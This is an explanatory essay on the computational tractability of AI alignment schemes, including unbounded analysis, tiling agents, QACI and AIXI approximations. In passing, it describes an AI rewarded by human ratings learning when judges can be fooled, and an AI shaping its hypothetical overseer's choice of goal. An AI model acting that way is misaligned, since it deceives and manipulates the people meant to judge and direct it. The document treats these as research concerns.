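# The computational tractability of schemes for aligning AI agents

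## What does it mean for an alignment scheme to be computationally tractable?

In AI research, an agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. A chess program is an agent, and so is a language model connected to a web browser and instructed to book flights. An alignment scheme is a stated procedure for building or training an agent so that it does what its designers or users want. In probably the most familiar scheme, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the system towards the kind of answer that people prefer.

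Theorists often describe an agent that considers every hypothesis about what its user wants, weighs each one by the evidence, works out the consequences of every available plan, and picks the plan with the best result on average. The mathematical description of such an agent can be complete. A fully specified program that would solve the problem on a computer of physically impossible size or speed is called an unbounded solution. Real machines run bounded agents, which have limited computing time and memory. Computational tractability concerns how far an unbounded solution is from something a bounded agent could run.

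An alignment scheme is computationally tractable if the resources it needs grow moderately with the size of the problem and are available in practice. Size might mean the number of steps an agent plans ahead, the number of states the world can be in, or the length of the text the agent reads. A scheme whose requirements grow slowly may still need more resources than anyone has, even for small problems. If the requirements grow rapidly, the scheme may still be usable on small problems.

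### Three ways a scheme can fail to run

Some schemes require a quantity that no program can compute, however fast the hardware. The classic example of an uncomputable problem is the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop when run on that input. AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, is also uncomputable.

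Other schemes are computable but astronomically slow, like playing perfect chess. Chess has a finite number of positions, so a program could in principle work backwards from every possible ending and never make a mistake, but no one expects to build a computer that could finish the calculation. A researcher can implement such a scheme and see it succeed on a toy problem with five states, but this is weak evidence that it would work on a problem with fifty, and even weaker evidence that it would work in the real world.

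Some schemes run on existing hardware but make a system far more expensive than a rival built without them. If a safe assistant needs ten times the computing power of an equally capable unsafe one, the obstacle is commercial. Researchers call the extra cost, or the loss of performance, the alignment tax.

Waiting for better computers makes expensive schemes more affordable but solves very few other tractability problems. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the nonprofit institute Epoch AI, estimates that chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, computation becomes ten times cheaper in just under six years. A scheme that needs 10⁶⁰ operations requires about 10³³ times as many operations as the largest training runs, so its developers would have to wait about 190 years, if physics allowed the trend to continue that long. They can instead approximate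 the scheme, which is the only option when the ideal is uncomputable. But any theorem about the ideal agent must then be proved again for the approximation, and often nobody has done so.

### How fast the cost grows

The computation required grows polynomially if it stays within a constant multiple of some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. It grows exponentially if n is in the exponent, as in 2ⁿ. Doubling n multiplies n² by four and n³ by eight, while adding just one to n doubles 2ⁿ.

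Polynomial growth in running time is routine in commercial systems. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page summarises a September 2026 measurement of how long language models take to start answering as the prompt gets longer. The delay grew with the square of the prompt's length for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, and nearly in proportion to the length for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. A customer with a very long document will notice the difference, but both delays grow far more slowly than an exponential would.

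One way to see the effect of exponential growth is to consider how far the largest available amount of computation would go in a brute-force search. In September 2025, forecasters began work on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a question about whether anyone would use 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP) on one model before June 2027. A FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. At that time, the largest training run Epoch AI had estimated was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

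Suppose someone faces n yes-or-no choices and examines every combination, using one operation for each. There are 2ⁿ combinations. Since 2⁸⁸ is about 3.1 × 10²⁶ and 2⁸⁹ is about 6.2 × 10²⁶, the Grok 4 budget is enough for 88 choices but not 89. This is very few, since an agent that decides between left and right once a second makes 88 choices in a minute and a half. Recording those choices takes 88 bits, the same as eleven characters of text at eight bits per character.

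One operation per combination is also an unrealistically low estimate. If scoring a combination takes one pass through a neural network with a hundred billion weights, at roughly two operations per weight, the same amount of computation covers only 51 choices. Each further choice doubles the computation required. Epoch AI estimates that the Grok 4 run cost $490 million. At that rate, a brute-force search over 100 choices would cost about $1.2 trillion, even with only one operation per combination.

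Newer and larger training runs barely increase the number of yes-or-no choices that can be covered. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times count of nearly 10²⁷ operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which would cover 89 choices. By the same count, GPT-1 used 18 quintillion operations in 2018, enough for 63. A fifty-million-fold increase in arithmetic over eight years therefore added 26 choices. An informal estimate in the LessWrong forum discussion of *My picture of the present in AI* also gives about 10²⁷ operations for Anthropic's Mythos, based on some 200,000 H100 chips (Nvidia's data-centre processor) running for three months at 40% of their peak speed.

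These figures are all uncertain. Epoch AI warns that its Grok 4 estimate rests on vague public statements from xAI, and its *AI models* database allows a "speculative" entry to be wrong by a factor of thirty in either direction. An error that large would shift the answer here by only about five choices. Growth in compute also has little effect. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has risen fivefold a year since 2020, which adds 2.3 choices a year.

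However, a problem with 2ⁿ possibilities does not always take 2ⁿ steps to solve. A road map can contain exponentially many routes between two towns, but a navigation program can still find the shortest one quickly. Any stretch of a shortest route is itself a shortest route between its endpoints, so the program can discard most routes without looking at them. The number of possibilities shows only how long it would take to check them all, and whether a faster method exists depends on the structure of the problem.

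### Complexity classes, hard cases and typical cases

Computer scientists group yes-or-no problems into classes by the resources needed to solve them, and four of these classes come up repeatedly in work on alignment.

- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.
- NP contains the problems where every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, though finding the proof may take a long search. Whether a timetable exists that satisfies a school's list of constraints is a problem of this kind.
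- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory and no limit on time. A typical one is whether the first player can force a win in a board game of limited length, where a good move has to hold up against every reply.
- NEXP is the exponential counterpart of NP: the proof of a "yes" may be exponentially long, and checking it may take exponential time.

Each class contains the ones above it. Mathematicians have proved that NEXP is strictly larger than NP, so some problems in NEXP have no polynomial-time solution. Very few researchers believe that P equals NP or that P equals PSPACE, but no one has disproved either. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it belongs to PSPACE and every other problem in PSPACE can be efficiently translated into it. The claim that such a problem has no fast general method depends on the unproven belief that P and PSPACE differ.

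These are also statements about the worst case, meaning the computation needed for the hardest input of each size. The average case, which is the average computation over a stated distribution of inputs, can be far lower. The simplex method, a standard tool for planning production and transport, takes exponential time on inputs that mathematicians constructed to make it slow, but it is fast on nearly all the problems companies use it for. A hardness theorem therefore doesn't settle whether a scheme could handle the problems its users have.

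A system that goes wrong on one input in a million has a very low average error rate, but this is little help if that one input leads to a disaster, or if an adversary chooses the inputs. An average also holds only for the distribution of inputs it was calculated over. An agent's actions change the situations it meets next, so the distribution its developers tested may not be the one it faces a month later.

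### The four budgets

People usually quote the budget for training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training took 246 million H100-hours and that the cost of frontier training runs is growing 3.5-fold a year. A scheme in which developers compare five separately trained copies of a model requires five such runs.

Running compute is the compute an agent uses each time it acts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) counts it separately from research and training compute, which makes sense because a developer trains a given model once but pays for every answer it produces. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher at the company used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026, at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. If an alignment scheme ran the model ten times for each answer so that the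 copies could check one another, the median would rise to $24,000 a day.

Human time is the hardest resource to increase. Someone who makes one careful judgment a minute for a working year of 2,000 hours makes 120,000 of them. If each question in a tree splits into two, the seventeenth split produces more than 130,000 questions, so one person working at that pace could not answer them all in a year. Hiring more people helps, but only to a degree. OpenAI reports that the working weeks it documented on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September 2026. On Epoch AI's trend, training compute would nearly triple in eight months. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one covers a single company's staff time and the other covers a whole industry's training runs, but it would be surprising if human time kept pace with compute for long.

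The remaining budget is the compute needed to check the result. It is the easiest to forget, because an agent can work well for years without anyone having checked it. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible three-token prompts. Running a network with a hundred billion weights on all of them would take a few times 10²⁶ operations, roughly as many as it took to train Grok 4, and would still leave every longer prompt untested.

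Designers can often reduce the resources needed at one stage by using more at another. In distillation, for instance, they train a fast network to imitate the output of a slower process. This takes more compute during training but less when the system runs. Somebody also has to establish that the imitation is faithful.

### What deep learning supplies instead

Deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI systems, offers three cheap operations to anyone who wants to approximate an ideal agent.

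One is gradient descent. *How to Train Your Robot*, an article in the newsletter Construction Physics, describes how developers feed the model an input, compare its output with the correct one, and adjust the model's parameters (its weights) to shrink the difference. For the biggest models, they repeat this over tens of trillions of tokens of data. A hundred billion weights at sixteen bits each amount to 1.6 trillion yes-or-no choices, far too many to try every combination. Instead, gradient descent calculates at each step which small change to all the weights at once would reduce the error, and makes that change. This usually produces a good set of weights, but no theorem guarantees that it is the best set, or that the network will behave on unfamiliar inputs as it did on the training data.

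A forward pass, a single run of the trained network from input to output, takes a fixed and modest amount of arithmetic per token, however hard the question is. An ideal agent might have to reconsider all its hypotheses to produce the same answer.

Sampling replaces the sum over all possible outcomes with an average over a few drawn at random. The error depends on how widely the outcomes vary and on the number of samples, and quadrupling the number of samples halves it. The error does not depend on the number of possible outcomes, so sampling works even when there are too many to enumerate. However, it can easily miss rare outcomes. Ten thousand samples have a 99% chance of missing an outcome whose probability is one in a million.

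| Ideal operation | Usual substitute | What the substitute leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior: the correct probability of every hypothesis, given the observations | Learned predictor | Accuracy on data unlike the training data |
| Exact maximisation: the best of all possible plans | Reinforcement learning: trial and error that makes rewarded actions more likely | How far the learned behaviour falls short of the best plan |
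| Exact expectation over all outcomes | Average over samples | Rare outcomes that no sample happens to include |
| Proof that the agent meets its specification | Testing | Every input outside the test |

Replacing a posterior with a learned predictor can make an alignment scheme harder to implement. Suppose developers train a network to predict data that come from many different hypotheses, and penalise it by the standard logarithmic measure of error. With perfect training, the network minimises the average penalty and makes exactly the same predictions as an ideal Bayesian agent. But it outputs only those predictions, not the probability of each hypothesis. If a scheme instructs the agent to stop and ask its user whenever two plausible hypotheses disagree about what is safe, the developers still have to find out which hypotheses are plausible according to the network.

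## Why design an alignment scheme for an infinitely fast computer?

Some alignment researchers first look for a solution that assumes unlimited computing power, even though nobody could run it. They reason that if nobody could write a program to solve a problem even under that assumption, then nobody understands the problem yet, and faster hardware won't help. They call this approach unbounded analysis, and much of it comes from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In a comment on *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment* (2020), by johnswentworth, MIRI researcher Abram Demski named an essay by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky as the standard reference on the approach.

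A program passes this test only if people know how to specify every step. A program that plays perfect chess passes, but a safe and helpful general AI fails because nobody knows how to write that program for a computer of any size.

### The chess precedent

In the 1830s Johann Maelzel toured American cities with the Automaton Chess-Player, a mechanical figure that beat nearly everyone who played it. Edgar Allan Poe correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside. His essay, which Pollin (1997) reprints in *April 1836 (Texts)*, also argues that no pure machine could do what the Automaton did. Poe knew of Charles Babbage's calculating machine, but he thought chess was different. He wrote that a builder can arrange wheels to carry out a calculation because each step follows from the one before, while in chess no move follows necessarily from the last and the opponent may do anything.

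Poe lacked the idea of a search tree. A machine doesn't need to predict its opponent's reply if it has computed an answer to every possible one. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) described how to do this by following every line of play to its end, then working backwards to find the best move now.

He also showed why nobody could use it. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives 10¹²⁰. A machine that examined a million lines a second would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. (This is an understatement. Shannon's own figures give about 10¹⁰⁶ years.)

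Shannon's practical alternative was to search only a few moves ahead and score the positions reached with a rough formula: 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn, and small adjustments for weak pawns and freedom of movement. The machine then works backwards from these scores as if they were the results of finished games. Unlike the exact method, this approximation can throw away a won position. Shannon gave the example of a search that stops just after the machine has captured a queen. The formula scores the machine as a queen ahead, even when the opponent is about to take a queen back.

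IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 47 years after Shannon's paper. Programmers first needed several new ideas, including alpha-beta pruning. Once a program using this method finds a single reply that makes a move worse than an alternative it already has, it skips the other replies to that move. It still chooses a move as good as a full search to the same depth would find. In the best case, pruning reduces the number of lines to about its square root, which would turn Shannon's 10¹²⁰ into 10⁶⁰. That is still too many to search, so Deep Blue also had to stop each line early and estimate how good the resulting position was.

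Yudkowsky concludes that someone with an unbounded solution may still have decades of work to do, while someone without one, like Poe, can't even start. The history partly supports him. Shannon knew what his practical program was approximating, because it was the impractical one with its search cut short. But in 1914 Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built a machine that forced checkmate with a king and rook against a lone king. It followed explicit rules for that ending and did not need a general theory of chess.

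Another argument in Poe's essay fits the moral less well. The Automaton sometimes lost, and Poe thought a true machine would always win, because the principle that let it win one game would extend to all of them. Shannon called this a non sequitur. For a machine with unlimited time, though, Poe was nearly right, since the same exhaustive search that finds one forced win finds every forced win. He ignored how much computation the search would take, which is an easy mistake to make in unbounded analysis.

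### How the method goes wrong

Yudkowsky himself lists several pitfalls. The most obvious is that nobody can run the code, so errors that a failed run would expose can survive for years. He imagines a theorist who declares that a chess program should choose the move with the greatest "ideal goodness", and represents this quantity with a Greek letter. The paper looks rigorous, but a programmer who tried to implement it would write the code to display the board and accept moves, then have nothing to put in the function that returns a move's goodness. Yudkowsky suggests trying to write the program on a whiteboard, which would reveal the gap sooner.

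The undefined term can be much harder to spot than this. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an ideal agent, Alexei, who is playing a video game and can hold the entire game in his mind. He may not know which game he is playing, but he knows how any given game would respond to any input. He never has to think about himself, because he is outside the game and nothing in it can change how he reasons.

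A real agent is part of the world it acts on, so a robot can drop an anvil on its own head. A theorist who wants to keep AIXI's mathematics might say that the agent maximises its expected reward plus R, where R is the value of everything its actions do to its own hardware. This formula covers the anvil, but R is only a name for the part of the problem that nobody understands. Nobody can say how to compute R, even with unlimited computing power, so the theorist no longer has an unbounded solution.

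Theorists can also assume away the hard part of a problem. Yudkowsky sees a paper that was too easy to write as a warning sign of this, and his main example is an agent that designs its own replacement.

### An agent that builds its successor

Suppose an agent can rewrite its own code or build a replacement. Its designers want every successor in the chain to pursue the same goals. MIRI researchers call this the tiling agents problem, because each agent should fit onto the last like another copy of the same tile.

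Even with unlimited computing power, an agent could not vet a more capable successor by simulating it exactly. The agent would have to carry out all of the successor's computation, then do more to work out the consequences and judge whether they are good. It would therefore have to be larger than the successor. Each generation would have to be smaller than the one before, so an agent that wanted to become more capable could never approve an upgrade this way.

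The agent therefore can't simulate its successor exactly, and has to approve it without foreseeing its particular actions. People already do this. Deep Blue's engineers couldn't predict its moves (if they could, they could have played chess as well as it did), but they had good reasons to expect it to try to win. Yudkowsky uses the term Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, for not knowing what a more capable agent will do. Vingean reflection is reasoning about such an agent in general terms, well enough to decide whether to trust it.

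A more demanding version of the problem replaces simulation with proof. Both agents reason in a formal logical system and act only when they can prove that an action is safe. The first agent must prove that anything the second agent proves safe really is safe, but it no longer needs to know what the second agent will do.

If both agents use the same logical system, the first agent is trying to prove that its own proofs can be trusted. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 limits its ability to do this. A consistent system of the usual kind can prove "if S is provable in this system, then S is true" only when it can already prove S. The agent would therefore need a separate proof for every future action, which is what it was trying to avoid. It can approve a successor that uses a weaker logical system, but then each generation is logically weaker than the last, much as exact simulation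 made each successor smaller.

This shows well what unbounded analysis can achieve. The obstacle remains even with unlimited time to search for proofs, so slow hardware can't be the cause. It is much less clear how much the obstacle matters for real systems, which almost never act on proofs. Yudkowsky accepts that it might be an artefact of the logical setup and might disappear for an agent that reasons with probabilities, but he would want someone to show how. By his account, researchers worked on tiling agents on paper for about nine years before anyone tried to run a toy version, and their best solution was still unsatisfactory.

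### Three goals stated for unlimited computers

Tiling is about preserving a goal. Other researchers have used unlimited computation to say what the goal should be.

One way to do this is to describe a process by which people would work out what they want, and make its outcome the goal. Nick Bostrom calls this indirect normativity. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) offered what he believed was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

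*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes the proposal as starting with a mathematical model of one person's brain, then specifying an environment where the simulated person has powerful resources and can deliberate for a very long time. According to the discussion of *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, the process probably ends by producing a single number, which the AI tries to influence. This can work if the simulated person has enough computing power to figure out how the real world goes, including what the AI does, and then scores the result.

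A physical computer might be able to simulate the brain. If this took 10¹⁵ operations a second, the computation that trained Grok 4 would be enough to simulate about 16,000 years of thought. An accurate model of a particular brain is much harder to get, and the simulated person's own computer may be so powerful that no physical machine could replace it.

The AI is meant to form beliefs about what the answer would be without running the whole computation, as a mathematician might guess the result of a calculation too long to finish. Christiano later acknowledged the basic worry that an AI could be capable enough to acquire power and still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition of its goal. Nobody has specified how good an approximate prediction would have to be.

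A participant in the *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* discussion raised an objection that more computing power would not remove. The simulated person's decision may depend on how they expect the AI to behave, so the AI could behave in whatever way would lead that person to choose a goal that is easy to maximise, even though the two never communicate. The participant came to see this as a fairly strong argument against indirect normativity in general.

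June Ku's MetaEthical.AI derives values from brains as they are. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, which calls the proposal "AIXI for Friendliness", assumes unlimited computation and a complete low-level causal model of the world and every adult brain in it. For each brain, the AI looks for a decision algorithm that matches the structure of the brain's causal processes and gives the most compressed description of the brain's behaviour. It then works out what the brain's concepts refer to and what the person would value if they were fully rational. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* describes the result as a single ethical goal function built from the models of the world and the brains.

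Ku wrote this as program code and invited readers to point to any function in it that nobody knows how to compute. That is a serious answer to the problem of undefined terms, but no physical computer could run the program. If the AI considered only algorithms that fit into 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of text, it would have about 10³⁰¹ candidates per brain, far more than the lines of play in Shannon's chess tree. One reader also doubted that there is a stable answer to find, because people's moral views may depend more on the status games around them than on any fundamental norms. If so, the AI could complete every calculation and still return values that would have been different in another social circle.

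Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual intervals, or QACI, require less theory about what values are. A real user receives a question and later writes an answer. The AI looks for that question and answer inside mathematical descriptions of the world, replaces the question with a different one, and calculates what the user would have written instead. Leake and Persson set out this goal mathematically in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*.

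The scheme leaves a great deal of work to the hypothetical user. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* suggests that the AI needs to make only one decision, since that decision can be to run again with different inputs. The user can also settle which theory of decision-making the AI should follow, and how it should reason about being part of the world. Unlike R, these are defined, because there is a fact about what the user would write. But whether a person could solve those problems in the time available depends on the person and can't be settled mathematically.

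QACI is also uncomputable as stated. Its measure of simplicity is based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. No program can calculate this length for every object, for reasons closely related to the halting problem. A developer would have to replace the measure as well as speed up the simulation, and a different measure might select a different world or user.

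### Is unlimited computing power the right simplification?

johnswentworth compares research planning to a road trip. A driver going from New York to Los Angeles doesn't start by looking for petrol stations, because they are everywhere. The driver of an electric car plans around the charging points. Computing power and data are both growing quickly, so he treats them as petrol stations, and predictive power along with them. Researchers should imagine a system whose predictions are as good as possible and ask what would still go wrong. For example, if developers rewarded such a system for high ratings from human judges, it would know exactly when a judge could be fooled. Better prediction makes that problem worse.

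Another participant in the discussion, Donald Hobson, thought the method's main benefit was to let researchers solve one part of a problem without solving the rest. A brute-force search is easier to describe than an efficient training algorithm, and a good infinite algorithm gives people a place to start looking for finite ones. John Maxwell was more doubtful, pointing out that some failures appear only with unlimited computing power. For example, theorists worry that an ideal predictor that considers every possible program might trust malicious ones, but nobody plans to build that predictor.

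In reply, johnswentworth said that designers may use unlimited computation but don't have to. Any solution to the realistic problem also solves the unlimited version, so the unlimited version can't be harder. If the ideal predictor causes the trouble, designers can leave it out.

This reply is correct if the extra computing power goes only to the designers. It fails if that power also strengthens something they have to cope with, such as a rival agent or a learned system that searches harder for loopholes. The argument from growth is also weaker than it looks, because approximation is what made prediction practical, and exhaustive search is still impractical. Even at one operation per line, and with computation becoming ten times cheaper every six years, it would take more than five centuries for the cost of searching Shannon's 10¹²⁰ lines to fall to that of training Grok 4. Whether a scheme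 can ever run may therefore depend on a subproblem that is easy with unlimited computing power.

MIRI's writers have another reason for starting with theory. Soares and Fallenstein's *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* opens by describing possible systems that are smarter than the best human brains in practically every field and can develop their own strategies for exerting control. If the first serious failure of such a system could be irreversible, developers can't rely on running it to find its flaws. Unbounded models also give researchers a precise object to argue about. AIXI was the first fully specified agent in which they could show how great capability and bad goals can go together.

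Critics from the bounded-rationality tradition think that assuming an infinitely fast computer leaves out too much. They see intelligence as largely the ability to cope with limited time and memory by deciding what to ignore, when to stop thinking, and which rough model is good enough. A theory that ignores these limits may describe something unlike any brain or computer. Taking them into account also explains features of human thought that look irrational when compared with an ideal reasoner.

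The critics also argue that some of the paradoxes come from assuming infinite resources too early. Two agents with unlimited computers can't each fully simulate the other, because each simulation would have to contain the other one, but finite agents never try to do this. They would start with finite agents and ask what happens as the agents' resources grow. This would allow safety guarantees that are awkward to state for an unlimited agent, such as a guarantee that a system becomes more cautious at a known rate as its computing power increases, until it receives more training about what people want.

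Christiano himself argued in 2016 that researchers should try to align AI built with existing techniques. Developers have since built language models by training networks on text, without first writing down an ideal general intelligence and approximating it, which gives this view some support. But alignment may not go the same way, because a language model's errors are visible in its output, while a flaw in its goals may not be.

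Defenders can answer part of the objection by restricting what counts as an unbounded solution. Under one proposed rule, the solution must be the limit of algorithms that a sufficiently large real computer could run, so that more computing power always brings the agent closer to it. But the rule allows progress to be so slow that an agent running on every computer on Earth might still behave nothing like the ideal.

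## How much of the ideal agent AIXI survives on a real computer?

AIXI is probably the best-known unbounded solution in AI theory. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter invented it, and his *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) presents it as both a definition of the problem of intelligence and a solution to it.

AIXI interacts with the world in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action, a, and receives a percept, e, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward, r. It tries to collect as much reward as possible by cycle m, the end of its lifetime.

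### The equation

AIXI doesn't know what produces its percepts, so it considers every program that could. It gives each possible sequence of percepts a weight, ξ (the Greek letter xi):

ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−length(p))

The sum covers every program p that outputs those percepts when it receives those actions, and length is measured in bits. In cycle k, AIXI then takes this action:

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

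The brackets after each "max" or Σ hold the quantity that it ranges over, and "argmax" means the action that achieves the maximum.

AIXI learns only by giving zero weight to any program that gets a past percept wrong. Among the remaining programs, each extra bit of length halves the weight, so AIXI favours simple explanations without ruling out complicated ones. Suppose only two programs fit the past, one of 20 bits and one of 23. The shorter one has eight times the weight, so its probability is 8/9. If both programs predict a reward of 0.1 for pressing the left button, but the longer one predicts 1 for the right button and the shorter one predicts 0, AIXI presses the right button, because its expected reward is 1/9, slightly more than 0.1.

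AIXI plans using the alternating "max" and Σ. It works backwards from the last cycle, choosing its best action at each step and averaging over the world's possible responses. This is the exhaustive chess search that Shannon described, with an average in place of the opponent's best reply. The search would be too slow even if AIXI knew which program was running the world. With two possible actions and two possible percepts, each cycle multiplies the number of futures by four. At one operation per future, the computation that trained Grok 4 would cover 44 cycles.

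### How uncomputable is it?

AIXI has a worse problem than slow planning, because a computer can't always determine whether a program will output a given percept. It has to run the program to find out, and some programs run forever without producing anything. Because of the halting problem, no general method can identify all of these programs.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) measured how uncomputable AIXI is. The mildest kind of uncomputable quantity is limit-computable, meaning that an ordinary program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, though nobody can tell when it has settled. The halting problem is limit-computable because a program can run another program, answer "it never stops", and change its answer if that program stops. The final answer will be right, but a user who sees "it never stops" can't rely on it, because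 it may still change. An ordinary computer can't approach anything harder, even in this weak sense.

No version of AIXI is computable. If AIXI were computable, someone could write a world that simulates it, gives no reward as long as the agent does what the simulation predicts, and gives full reward forever after the first deviation. This world would be a program, so AIXI would assign it some weight. AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from its usual behaviour, until deviating looked better. But the simulation would predict whatever AIXI judged best, so AIXI could never deviate, which is a contradiction. The same construction shows that for any deterministic agent that runs on a real computer, there is some computable world where it gets no reward and a different agent would do very well.

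Letting AIXI choose any action within a small margin of the best makes its problem easier, but still not computable. An exact agent sometimes has to determine whether two actions have precisely the same value, which is harder than finding the larger of two different values. An approximate agent can ignore ties.

For an agent with no fixed lifespan, Leike and Hutter also had to repair Hutter's original definition, which counts only rewards in futures that go on forever. Suppose one button gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives 0.01 and the world continues with no further reward. The original agent presses the second button. If the agent counts all rewards and accepts approximately best actions, it becomes limit-computable. It still isn't computable in general, because for some choices of programming language for AIXI's hypotheses, even choosing approximately best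 actions would solve the halting problem.

An agent that already knows its world can compute an approximately best action, provided the world is computable and never ends. AIXI is uncomputable because it learns over all programs, whereas planning only takes exponential time. Practical versions of AIXI differ mainly in which of these two problems they tackle.

### AIXItl: a limit on length and time

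AIXItl, Hutter's own scaled-down version of AIXI, considers only programs of at most l bits and runs each for at most t steps per cycle. Each program is a candidate agent that outputs an action and an estimate of its expected reward. Before it starts, AIXItl searches for formal proofs that a program never overestimates this reward, and discards any program without one. In each cycle it runs all the remaining programs and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate.

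This takes on the order of t × 2ˡ steps per cycle. For l = 100, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ candidates. If each gets a million steps, choosing a single action takes about 1.3 × 10³⁶ operations, or 2.5 billion times the computation used to train Grok 4. A 100-bit limit is also very tight. A network with a hundred billion weights would need l = 1.6 trillion, and 2ˡ would then have about 480 billion digits.

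Hutter proves that AIXItl is, in a formal sense, more intelligent than any other agent with the limits t and l. But AIXItl itself uses about 2ˡ times as much time as those agents, so the theorem doesn't show that it is the best use of a given computer. Research on bounded optimality addresses that question. AIXItl shows that a computable agent can keep some of AIXI's properties, but nobody could build AIXItl itself.

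### MC-AIXI-CTW: context trees and sampled plans

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011), by Joel Veness and colleagues, describes a version of AIXI that they built and ran on ordinary hardware. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, uses context trees in place of all programs. A context tree predicts the next bit of experience from the last few bits, and trees differ in how many bits they use in each situation.

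The number of trees grows faster than exponentially with their maximum depth, which is how far back they reach. There are 458,330 trees of depth five or less, and about 210 billion of depth six or less. The agent still averages over all of them exactly, with more weight on simpler trees. Because the trees share parts, context-tree weighting can update the whole average by changing only the nodes on one path from root to leaf, which is seven nodes for depth six.

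The agent plans by sampling possible futures from its learned model. It runs more simulations of actions that have gone well so far, but sometimes tries the others. With enough simulations, its estimates approach the values that a full search of the same model would give.

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on small mazes, guessing which door hides a tiger, noughts and crosses, rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent, a simplified form of poker, and a version of Pac-Man where the player sees only part of the maze. The agent started without knowing the rules. It came close to the best possible score on most of the smaller problems. In Pac-Man it learned to find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after a power pill made them vulnerable.

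These were impressive results for one general method in 2011. However, a context tree can't represent a rule that depends on events outside its window, such as a door that opens on the hundredth visit, and a longer window takes more experience to learn from. Deep networks soon became the main method for harder video games. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report largely by researchers at Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) say that better approximations of AIXI are an active area of research, but concede that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

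### Self-AIXI: predicting one's own actions

Self-AIXI, the agent introduced by Elliot Catt and colleagues in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), keeps the sum over all worlds but replaces the search over plans with predictions of its own future behaviour. To make these predictions, it weighs many possible policies (rules for choosing actions) according to how well they have predicted its actions so far. It then estimates how much reward would follow each available action if it went on to behave as predicted, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

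The agent therefore maximises only over its next action and averages over everything after that, and the average is easy to estimate by sampling. Comparing two actions over 44 cycles, with 10,000 simulated futures each, takes 880,000 simulated cycles, whereas the full search covers about 3 × 10²⁶ futures. One step of planning can be enough in the long run because each choice improves slightly on the behaviour the agent expected of itself, and the agent then learns to expect the improved behaviour. The simulations still need AIXI's predictions of the world, so sampling does not make Self-AIXI any more computable.

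Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI's performance converges to AIXI's. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, found two gaps in the proof. The proof assumed that the agent's true policy was among those the agent considered, without showing any set of policies for which this holds. Wyeth and colleagues filled this gap. They did not fill the second, which is that the proof relied on a technical condition about situations the agent never reaches, and nobody had shown this condition to hold for any combination of policies and worlds.

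The second gap is serious. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) show in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that Self-AIXI does not always converge to AIXI. For example, suppose the agent expects that it would waste whatever it found behind a certain door. It therefore never opens the door, and never learns that it would have behaved sensibly.

Random exploration is one solution. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, prove that an exploring version of Self-AIXI eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible performance, without the condition about unreached situations. They also introduce AIQI, an agent that predicts the total reward that will follow each action instead of modeling the world. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction and occasionally acts at random. AIQI has the same long-run guarantee. Earlier work had shown that no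 deterministic agent, including AIXI, can have this guarantee for small margins.

The guarantee is weaker for safety than it looks, because it compares the agent with the best it could still do from its current situation. An agent that has wrecked its own hardware by a random action still meets this standard, since nothing it could do would earn more reward. Kim and Lee must also assume that the correct predictor is among those the agent considers.

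### Networks trained on random programs

The sum over programs remains the hardest part to replace. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to train a network to imitate it. They ran randomly generated programs for a limited time and trained networks to predict the next symbol of the output. A random generator produces short programs more often than long ones, so the training data automatically favor simplicity. A perfectly trained network would match the ideal average over programs.

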